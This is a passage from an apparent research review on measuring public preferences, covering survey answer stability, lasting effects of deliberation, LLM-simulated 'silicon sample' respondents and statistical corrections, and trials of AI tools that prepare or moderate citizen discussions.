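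The timing of changes in a person's answers can help explain them. Fatigue should make answers worse towards the end of a session and wear off by the next one. A change of mind should carry over to the next session and to related questions. If the wording caused the change, the old answer should return when the old wording does. Randomly assigning the wordings will show their average effect.

Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. But stated reasons are imperfect evidence. The most stable participants in the kidney experiment said they relied on more features than their choices reflected, and people don't always notice that their opinions have changed.

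Researchers also need a control group. Extreme answers are more likely than moderate ones to be exaggerated by chance, so some people who give them will move towards the middle on a second questionnaire whatever happens in between. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a US deliberative poll on climate and energy in which even the control group seems to have shown this pattern. Without that group, the organisers could have mistaken the pattern for an effect of the discussion.

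### Running the tests with AI

Most surveys skip these tests because they take time and money. An AI interviewer could repeat a question later in different words, vary the order of the options, ask why an answer changed, and present an opposing argument chosen for that person. It could also compare all of a person's answers and ask them to explain any contradictions before the interview ends.

Repeating questions is cheap even without AI. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. AI would save more on rewording questions. They allow two to four hours of skilled work for 1,000 pairs of equivalent questions, which is at most about 14 seconds per pair and seems realistic only if a model drafts them. Someone still has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, as the reactor example shows. A full programme with retests after one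 or two weeks, several groups of raters, and interviews about how they understood the questions adds at least 50% to the cost.

Short tests are better at measuring the stability of a group's answers than an individual's. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. But even with 20, someone who changes 15% of their answers in the long run could easily change anywhere from none to 30% in the test. Interviewers also can't keep repeating questions, because people notice and get annoyed. An AI that tests an opinion by supplying counterarguments may also change that opinion.

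The evidence that AI makes the analysis cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it makes the measured preferences more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts by theme and a smaller model to find similar ones, so they could look for inconsistency in data that others had collected for other purposes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) used a language model to code transcripts of small-group discussions and linked them to each participant's answers before and after the discussions. This helps researchers study why opinions changed, and coding that much text by hand had been too expensive. To show a gain in accuracy, researchers would have to randomly assign people to interviews with or without the stability tests and compare how well the interviews predicted their choices weeks later.

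### How long deliberated opinions last

Opinions formed in deliberation may be well considered and still fade, as they mostly did within ten months of America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the reversal to fading memories, one-sided news and a return to familiar social circles during a bitter election campaign. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary of their research from Stanford's CDDRL, reports that the small changes that remained were still significant relative to the control group, but this conflicts with the original article.

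Opinions lasted better in a later *America in One Room* event on democratic reform, which brought together more than 500 people online. The organisers surveyed them again about three months afterwards:

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to felons after prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
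| Oppose partisan challenges to voters and ballots | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

These figures probably overstate how durable the changes were overall. The organisers' write-up covers only proposals on which the change was still significant relative to the control group after three months, so it would omit any proposals on which the change had faded completely.

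Longer deliberation might produce more stable opinions. Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018), in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, followed a panel in Edmonton, Canada, that spent 42 hours over six Saturdays on energy and climate policy. Opinions changed in two of the five policy areas, and those changes were still there six months later. Earlier studies, mostly of events lasting a weekend or less, had found little lasting effect. But only 55 people completed the panel, and the researchers compared them with a separate opinion poll instead of a control group surveyed at the same times, so outside events may explain some of the result.

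More recently, Siu reported on more than 400 first-time voters who deliberated in July 2024. Surveys before and after that year's election found that some of their opinion changes had persisted. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* followed its participants for longer, but its one-year results concern voting. Among those who had deliberated, people who considered climate important were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while in the control group the two were hardly related. The discussion seems to have affected how people connected climate with their vote, but the result doesn't show whether they still held the same views on particular climate policies.

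These events differed in length, subject and political setting as well as in the time before the follow-up, so they don't give a reliable estimate of how quickly opinions formed through deliberation fade. A government that wants to rely on an event's results a year later should remind the participants of the arguments and then ask them again. If their answers return to what they were just after the event, they had probably forgotten the reasons, but if not, they may have changed their minds.

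## Filling gaps in a sample with simulated respondents

A survey covers only the people who took part and the questions they had time for. Language models might fill both gaps. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would, and researchers call a set of them a silicon sample. Pollsters could use a silicon sample to replace human respondents, to predict people's answers to questions nobody asked them, or to supplement a real sample that is too small. The evidence is much better for supplementing a real sample than for replacing it.

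### How a silicon sample is made

The researcher starts with a description of a person, usually the age, sex, race, education and income of someone in a real survey. A program turns this into an instruction such as "You are a 52-year-old white woman in a rural area who finished high school", and adds the survey question and the permitted answers. The model outputs one of those answers. The researcher repeats this for thousands of descriptions to get a distribution of answers, which can be weighted to match the population, as in an ordinary survey.

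Simulating respondents is cheap. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated each of 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore 30 times. This cost about $604 when they gave the model a few questions at a time, and half as much when they gave it the whole questionnaire at once, which produced results at least as good. Simulating a person 30 times from the same description averages out the randomness in the model's output but adds no information about anyone in Singapore, so the 60,360 simulated respondents are not equivalent to 60,360 people.

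The method dates from *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of people in the American National Election Studies. The simulated voters gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the 2012 vote and the real ones 40.4%, according to *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The correlation between simulated and real votes was above 0.9 overall. But *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) points out that it was only about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. This suggests that the model mostly inferred people's votes from their party.

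Researchers soon found problems with this approach. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback gave opinions closest to those of liberal, well-educated, higher-income and non-religious Americans. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated averages were close to real ones, but that simulated respondents with the same profile gave answers that were too alike. When they estimated how opinions depended on personal characteristics, 48% of the estimates from simulated responses differed significantly from those for real people, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The models in these studies are long out of date, but the same problems keep appearing in tests of newer ones.

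### Replacing people

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the respondents to three surveys of Pew's own panel from early that year. Each survey had between 3,398 and 6,700 respondents, according to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), and each respondent had a detailed profile. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points. The table gives some of the larger errors, including two from the companion analyses *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* and *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge*.

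| Share of US adults who | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of how Donald Trump is handling his job | 34% | 46% |
| Find it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Think China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Know that the First Amendment guarantees press freedom | 52% | 98% |

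On a question that splits the public evenly, a random sample of ten people would also be off by about 12 points on average. Surveying more people would shrink that error, but simulating more respondents would not shrink the model's error, because it does not come from chance.

The errors were also hard to predict. The model somewhat overstated how many Americans worry about the cost of healthcare, but greatly understated how many worry about the price of electricity. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was accurate on a partly different set of questions, so a pollster can't tell in advance which results to trust. When opinion questions offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and simulated respondents chose it 4% of the time, even though the simulated respondents' instructions allowed for ignorance. A silicon sample can therefore understate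 how many people have no opinion on an issue.

Morris, Leff and Enns got better results on some questions in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which they wrote for Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer. Their simulation came within about 2 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was up to 12.8 points off. If that pattern is general, silicon samples work best on questions that already have plenty of real polls, where simulated ones are least needed.

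Results from other countries are no more encouraging. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate answers about immigration and ethics in Singapore. The averages were moderately close to the real ones, but opinions varied too little, and the correlations between answers differed from those among Singaporeans. In South Korea, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, simulated about 8,000 people with each of two models and asked which digital services they used. The overall error was 14–19 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to apply stereotypes about age, while EXAONE, developed in Korea, had errors consistent with a tendency to answer yes. So local training changed the kind of error but did not solve the problem.

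A simulation also has to outperform the methods a pollster could use without it. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Averaging the results of neighbouring countries gave a more accurate estimate of a country's opinions than the models did.

### Why the totals can be right and the people wrong

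Simulated respondents behave too much like typical members of their group. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared 14,000 Europeans' answers to 15 questions on attitudes with answers from simulated versions of them based on descriptions. The descriptions accounted for about 19% of the variation in the real answers. They accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 times as much in those from GPT-5-mini.

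The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the real person's answers. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because if a description explains 19% of the variation, even the best possible prediction from it has a correlation of only √0.19, or about 0.44, with the person's answer. The models fell well short of that limit too. Asking the models again didn't help, because the differences between repeated runs amounted to only 12% of the variation among real people that the descriptions left unexplained.

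Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar stereotyping in four models, using questions from the US General Social Survey and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group as the best one to target in 50–72% of cases. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also reports exaggerated group differences in the Pew experiment.

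Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that assigns each person the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on the US questions and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the international ones. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, so waiting for more capable models may not be enough. However, Chen and colleagues tested only models given a short demographic description, and a model trained on survey data might do better.

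Correcting the totals doesn't necessarily produce realistic people either. Suppose half the population wants stricter immigration rules and half wants a higher minimum wage. A package of both policies gives everyone something if these are different halves, but if they are the same half, it gives those people everything and the rest nothing. A silicon sample could get both totals right and still mislead a government about whether the package is a good compromise.

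Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem using 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They matched each real person to the simulated respondent whose full set of answers was most similar. They then compared the distances between answers for the worst-matched people with the corresponding distances between real people. The resulting score is 1 if the silicon sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

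| How the respondents were generated | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Before correction, the language models did worse than a random method that assembles simulated respondents from unrelated answers. That comparison is a little unfair, because the random method had the real totals and the language models didn't. Once corrected, the language models had the same information and did slightly better than the random method. But the statistical model still beat them, even when Kumagae and Kaneko tried larger language models, more reasoning and longer answer histories.

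### Predicting answers to questions not asked

A pollster who has already interviewed someone has their earlier answers as well as their age and education. Those answers should help predict the next one, and an AI representative that votes for someone would depend on this. Kumagae and Kaneko's coverage scores improved in all 12 comparisons when the model saw a respondent's full answer history instead of at most three answers. But a long answer history may not be enough. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 experiments with detailed individual profiles in which the correlation between predicted and real answers averaged about 0.2. According to Tigre and Souto, those profiles contained 500 or more earlier answers per person.

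People don't always give the same answer twice, so some researchers divide a model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers by the rate at which that person repeats them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that used this approach for simulations of 1,052 Americans. If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again and the model predicts 60% of them, the score is 0.75. This adjustment is fairer to the model, but it can also make the model look better than it is. If 55% of people give the most common answer, always predicting that answer scores 0.69 at the same repeat rate, without using any information about the individual. Researchers therefore need to report that baseline alongside the score.

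Simulations may predict differences between survey conditions more easily than levels of support. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, they have predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. If a model overstates support by 12 points under each of two question wordings, its estimate of the difference between them is still right. This makes silicon samples more plausible for trying out a questionnaire before spending money on real respondents, a use that Suchecki and Florès also recommend.

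### The augmented-sample experiment

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether simulated answers could improve a small human sample. They used 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, made by 267 volunteers in an online project during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They measured the group's preference for each of the 67 proposals by its win rate, the share of its pairings that it won.

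In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), researchers drew a random sample of the volunteers and further trained (fine-tuned) a language model on their choices. The model then used characteristics such as age, education and political orientation to predict the choices of 20% of the remaining volunteers. The researchers added these predictions to the sample's real choices and compared the resulting win rates with those from all 267 people's choices.

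With a 5% sample (about 13 people), the real choices alone explained about 30% of the variation (R²) in the full group's win rates. Adding the predictions raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample (about 67 people), the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers report an advantage for samples below 30%, although they tested only 5%, 25% and 50%.

The large gain for the smallest sample makes sense because thirteen people made only roughly 425 choices. Each proposal appeared in about 13 of those, so its win rate could easily be off by 25 points. Even mediocre predictions of individual choices are useful when estimates are that noisy. When trained on half the volunteers, the best model correctly predicted 77% of the other half's choices. Accuracy was higher for liberal and college-educated volunteers. Some models changed their answers in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals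 swapped places, so they would do badly on the option-order test for human respondents.

R² measures whether the win rates rise and fall together, so a model that doubled every gap between popular and unpopular proposals could still score 100%. This is a weakness here because simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences. The experiment also compared the augmented sample only with the raw one, not with a statistical method that smooths out noise using only the human data. Kim and Cho made that comparison in Korea. Their corrected silicon sample beat the smoothed human data only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses, and by at most 2.3 percentage points.

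The Brazilian result concerns only how well a sample represented the 267 volunteers. It doesn't show that the augmented sample represented Brazil, and the researchers didn't claim that it did. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might do better.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

Adding simulated answers directly to real ones also adds the model's errors. A better method uses the human answers to estimate those errors and remove them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply a version called prediction-powered inference. It requires a large file describing the population, such as census data, and a human survey that records the same characteristics. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both, and then

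estimate = (mean prediction over the population) + (mean of human answer minus prediction over the subsample)

where the subsample is the people who took the survey. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of the population supports a proposal. It predicts 58% for the 500 people surveyed, of whom 46% actually agree. The model is 12 points too high for the people whose answers are known, so the estimate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

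The same sum can be written as 46 + (60 − 58), which shows why the answer isn't just the survey's 46%. The predictions suggest that the 500 people happen to be of a type slightly less favourable than the population, so the formula raises the survey result by 2 points. The model's general tendency to overstate support cancels out because it affects both the 60 and the 58.

If the predictions are poor, however, that 2-point adjustment is mostly noise. It is therefore better to give it a weight w:

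estimate = (mean human answer) + w × (mean prediction over the population − mean prediction over the subsample)

Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of the human answers, σ_f the standard deviation of the predictions, ρ the correlation between the two, and n the number of people surveyed. If the population file is so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2wρσ_Yσ_f + w²σ_f²) / n

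This is smallest when w = ρσ_Y/σ_f. Putting that weight into the formula gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n

The estimate from the survey alone has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so adding the predictions reduces the variance as much as increasing the sample from n to n/(1 − ρ²) people would. If ρ = 0.5, the effective sample grows by a third, from 500 to 667, and the margin of error for a result near 50% falls from about 4.4 to 3.8 points. If ρ = 0.28, as for Gemini in Suchecki and Florès's experiment, the effective sample grows by only about 8%.

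The weight matters a lot when the predictions exaggerate the differences between people. Suchecki and Florès's figures imply that Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's did, despite the low correlation. With w = 1, such predictions would make an estimate from 500 interviews only about as precise as one from 370 interviews alone. The best weight would be around 0.3.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health measures from the National Health Interview Survey, with more than 3 million census records for each. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average. That is worth about 100 extra interviews in the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys did better, with average gains of about 7% for opinions and 12% for health.

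Language models have an advantage over statistical models when a question is new and has no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model needed about 1,000 human answers to do as well. But age and income predict people's health better than they predict most of their opinions, so a language model's predictions would probably be less accurate for a new political question.

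### What the human sample has to provide

The correction can't fix an unrepresentative survey. In the example, it assumes that the model's average error among the 500 respondents is the same as in the population, apart from chance. If supporters of the proposal were less willing to answer than opponents with the same characteristics, the 46% is too low, which makes the final 48% too low as well. The respondents also have to be real people, which researchers can no longer take for granted in online surveys.

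Tigre and Souto tested a related correction in simulations of this problem. It removed nearly all the bias when willingness to respond depended only on characteristics the researchers knew, but it required a record of everyone invited, including those who never replied. When willingness depended on the answer a person would give, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

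A correction that makes the estimate for the whole population more accurate can make the estimates for particular groups worse. Suppose a model overstates support by 20 points among men and is right about women. With equal numbers of each, the average error is 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from both groups' estimates gives the right total, but support among men is still 10 points too high, and support among women is now 10 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a real case in which a correction of this kind increased the bias for women by 58.5%. Correcting each group separately avoids this, but only if the survey includes enough people from each group.

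If a survey includes nobody from a group, researchers cannot measure the model's errors for that group. The group's estimate combines the model's prediction with a correction learned from other people. The model may also predict such groups worst. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work in Singapore in which simulations were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Researchers could not detect this gap in accuracy using a survey without Malay respondents.

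For one of their two models, Kim and Cho found that a corrected silicon sample had an advantage on groups missing from the human data used for the correction. But they could tell only because they had real answers from those groups to compare it with.

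## Using AI to support group discussion

A silicon sample can at best estimate what people think before they have talked to one another. To find out what they would think afterwards, someone has to hold the discussion, which takes a lot of staff. America in One Room had about 40 small groups, each with a moderator, as well as experts to answer questions. AI could take on several of the jobs around a discussion:

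- preparing participants, by helping them think through their own views first
- sharing out speaking time and drawing in quiet people
- rewording messages to make them politer or easier to understand
- supplying facts
- reporting back between rounds on what everyone has said

People still do the arguing, and usually they also draw the conclusions, unlike with systems that write a statement for the group to endorse.

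### The AI-guided reflection trial

The best evidence is on using AI to prepare people for a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven minutes with a chatbot would improve a later discussion among people. Of the 1,465 Americans recruited online, 1,173 completed the study, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

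Everyone read a short factual briefing and rated the policy from 1 to 7. They were then randomly assigned to spend seven minutes chatting with the AI, writing down their thoughts, or watching an unrelated video. Afterward, each person discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two others who had done the same activity, with no AI taking part.

The writers answered three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how someone who disagreed might argue. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 31B, was instructed to cover the same questions in replies of two or three sentences, without taking sides or praising anyone's opinion. For example, one supporter of the Medicaid rule told it that people who get help should contribute to society, and later that health is the source of wealth. The chatbot asked how these ideas fit together. The participant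 noticed that people need to be healthy to work, but under the rule would have to work to keep their healthcare. In the group discussion, this person called the logic sound but expected problems in carrying it out.

### Measuring the quality of a discussion

Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003 to rate parliamentary debates. They adapted it slightly for online chat. The index rates each relevant message on seven scales:

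| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: doesn't respond to others' points | 1: responds to them |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for affected groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
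| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: says they have value |
| Consensus-building | 0: sticks to a position | 2: looks for common ground on the policy |

A message's score is the sum of its seven component scores, and a group's score is the average of its messages' scores. "I'm against it" scores low. A message scores high if, for example, it acknowledges the benefits of facial recognition, explains why the technology is still too intrusive and proposes requiring a warrant. The index doesn't measure factual accuracy, so two complete reasons get full marks even if both are false.

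Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.23 points higher than those that had watched the video and 0.19 points higher than those that had written. The table shows each difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the groups' scores.

| Effect size (d) | All groups | Groups with disagreement | Groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation compared with video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
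| AI conversation compared with writing | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Writing compared with video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the conversation had no effect. That is a modest but real gain for a seven-minute conversation with a cheap chatbot. Writing answers to the same questions had no detectable effect, so the exchange with the chatbot seems to matter. But participants who talked with the AI were also more likely to say they had looked up information elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference.

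The gain came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the other 88, which were one-sided, all three conditions scored about the same, which makes sense because a group that already agrees has few counterarguments to respect. But with only 88 one-sided groups, the difference between them and the mixed groups could easily be due to chance. The topic may also have played a part, since most one-sided groups discussed public broadcasting. Regardless of preparation, one-sided groups became more extreme during the discussion, while mixed groups did not. Grouping people who disagree may therefore matter more than whether they use a chatbot.

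The weakest part of the trial is the scoring, which had to be done by a language model because there were 10,486 messages. The same model, Gemma, ran the chatbot, so the scores might favour a style of argument that participants had picked up from it. The scoring instructions didn't reveal which activity a group had done. Li and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score everything, and the two models' group scores had a correlation of 0.88, although Google makes both models.

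They also had people score 108 of the messages, with three raters for each. On the messages that both people and Gemma rated relevant, the total scores correlated at 0.70 but were within a point of each other only 48% of the time. On respect for affected groups, the correlation was only 0.05, although people and Gemma gave the same score to 73% of these messages. So Gemma's scores roughly separate good messages from bad ones, but 108 messages are far too few to show whether a gain of 0.23 points would hold if people did all the scoring.

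### When opinions moved

Talking to the AI affected when people changed their minds more than how much. Before the discussion, 30% of those who had talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who had written and 17% of those who had watched the video. During the discussion, the video group's ratings changed more than the AI group's. From start to finish, the average change was nearly the same in all three groups, at 0.73 to 0.79 points on the seven-point scale, and its direction didn't differ.

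The video was unrelated to the policy, so the 17% measures how often people change a rating within minutes for no apparent reason. That leaves about 13% who changed theirs because of the conversation. Some people in the AI condition must also have moved one way and then back, because the average movements before and during the discussion add up to 0.97 points, more than the overall change of 0.73.

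Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer anyone. That inference is reasonable for these three policies and this carefully neutral chatbot, but they rightly warn that it doesn't extend to ordinary chatbots. Because the last survey came right after the discussion, the trial can't show whether the better-prepared groups' opinions lasted longer. The trial found better discussion, which could plausibly lead to better-considered preferences but doesn't guarantee them.

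### Moderating the discussion

An automated moderator can work without a language model. Stanford's online platform, which America in One Room has used for online events, puts speakers in a queue, limits their turns and prompts people who have been silent. Fishkin and colleagues, who helped develop it, described it in the chapter *Achieving parity with human moderators*, which is on the reading list in RAND's *Enhancing Democracy with AI*. Matching human moderators would be enough to make such a platform worthwhile, because it can run many groups at once.

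Newer systems also respond to what people write. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks a group's chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, GPT-5 scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message when the group seems to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes the message. If someone posts in the meantime, the system discards its message and starts again.

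In a test of the system, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, members saw four facts that the whole group had and two that no one else had. Each member's own facts favored a different candidate, so the group had to share these facts to find the best one. The AI was not given the answer. Of the 46 groups without the AI, 15 (33%) chose correctly. The AI wrote to the whole group in another 46 groups and to each member privately in the remaining 46, and 26 groups (57%) chose correctly in each condition.

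A group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. So part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. More agreement is probably not the whole explanation, at least when the AI wrote to everyone, because those groups also brought up more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7).

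The results were less encouraging when there was no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities, for five minutes at a time. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, though participants preferred having one. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. An AI moderator may therefore be more useful for helping groups share facts than for settling differences in values, although five-minute discussions gave these groups little time to settle them.

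Neither experiment found that AI made participation more equal. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason participants gave for preferring the AI was that it was inclusive, but the transcripts showed no improvement in how equally people took part. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the AI nudged about three in five people in the groups it addressed publicly, but people's word counts were still about as unequal as without it. Organisers should therefore measure how much each person contributes instead of asking people whether they felt included.

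### Rewording messages and supplying facts

In an early trial of rewording, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested more considerate versions of one person's messages, which that person could accept or ignore. This improved the reported quality of the conversation and people's willingness to respect the other side's right to its view, but it didn't change people's positions on guns. That is the desired outcome for a tool meant to help people talk without influencing the result.

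Rewording can also help people who struggle with official language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. A small model marks what makes a sentence difficult, and a larger one rewrites it. In one example, the original sentence states that life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 was 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The rewritten version says that boys born in those years were expected to live 77 years and girls 81.

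The new sentence is much easier to read, but it changes the meaning slightly. Life expectancy is normally calculated from the death rates of the time, so it isn't a forecast for the babies born then. That hardly matters here, but a similar slip in a sentence about who loses a benefit could affect how people vote. A model could also change the meaning when it turns someone's personal story into a formal argument, another use Sharoff suggests, so that person should see the result before anyone else does.

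Language models also make factual mistakes. Sharoff points out that tying a model to a set of reference documents reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by having their chatbot tell people to look things up themselves.

### Waves in Camden

Waves is a €1 million trial of digital democracy run by the British think tank Demos and its partners. In the first phase, more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. In the second, 41 of them discussed adult social care in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* explains that the organisers chose the 41 at random to reflect the borough's population. But they chose from people who had volunteered an answer, so the group could still differ from other residents in its interest in the subject.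 The third phase took the group's ideas back to the wider public, and the fourth was to return the public's responses to the group so it could reach its final conclusions.

Trained facilitators led part of the discussion. For the rest, participants ran their own small groups, and the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views in the sessions with self-run discussions, but one participant reported that two others had hardly spoken and seemed nervous. Several found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Demos concludes that it is still unclear whether discussions can do without human facilitators. The trial couldn't have settled this because the same people experienced both formats and rated the sessions as a whole.

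### The Korean pension experiment

On 12 August 2026, the Korean Association for Policy Studies used AI to report back to about 250 people discussing pension reform, and also to write a new option for them. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *국민연금 개혁안 토론에 ‘인간과 AI의 협업’···시민 250명과 함께하는 ‘정책실험’* sets out the plan for the 100-minute session:

1. Participants hear experts explain three reform plans, vote for one without help from AI, and type in their reasons and any conditions for accepting it.
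2. AI summarises the answers by age and income group. Participants discuss the summaries with the experts and vote again.
3. AI writes a fourth plan based on the conditions people said they could accept, and participants accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it.

Plan A kept the pension age at 65 and had the government contribute 0.6% of GDP a year. Plan B raised the age to 68 and added 100 trillion won of surplus tax revenue, followed by 0.25% of GDP a year. Plan C also raised the age to 68 but relied on higher investment returns instead of government money. The AI's plan D was close to plan B, with an annual contribution of 0.3% of GDP.

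The servers couldn't handle 250 people at once, and parts of the process went unfinished, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Reform Plan Co-Developed by AI and Humans*. The article gives no vote shares, and the association said it would publish its findings after finishing the analysis. The association's president said that AI had reduced two months of expert work to an hour, but the experts had written the first three plans in advance, and the team had been developing its system since March.

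Even complete results would leave the effect of the AI unclear. Between the first and second votes, participants both saw the AI's summary and talked to experts again, so either could have changed their minds. Showing the summary to a random half of them would have separated the two effects. If age groups moved closer together, that might also be because people deferred to the majority.

The choice of plans also limited the result, because the AI could look for a compromise only among the options the experts had allowed. JoongAng Ilbo's *거꾸로 가는 연금개혁,적자 1970조 감소 대신 702조 증가안 선택* reported that in 2024 a group of 500 citizens had favoured higher contributions with higher benefits over a cheaper plan. Organisers had selected those citizens from a random sample of 10,000, while the 2026 participants signed up in advance for a session at an academic conference. All three of the 2026 plans kept benefits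 at the level set by the 2025 reform, below what the citizens had chosen. Yang Jaejin, one of the experts on the 2026 team, had publicly criticised the citizens' choice.

### Who is willing to take part

Using AI to run a discussion can also make people less willing to join it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, gave 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and told them at random that either a person or an AI would do each one. People were less interested in taking part when an AI would do the task, by 0.30 points against an average of 3.95, and they expected the discussion to be worse. They were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which researchers tend to see as its most promising use, but didn't mind it checking facts.

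The average effect is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations, but it depended on people's views of AI. Those who saw AI as beneficial and not very risky were about as willing to join either kind of discussion, while sceptics were less willing to join one that used AI. If half the population is sceptical of AI, and 8% of sceptics but 12% of everyone else accept an invitation, sceptics would make up only 40% of the group. This underrepresentation would matter most in a discussion about AI, but it could distort others too if sceptics also have different views on topics such as surveillance or jobs.

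Balancing the group by age, sex and education wouldn't reliably correct this, because the divide doesn't follow the usual demographic lines. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when they recruit and balance the group on those as well, or offer human moderators to people who want them.
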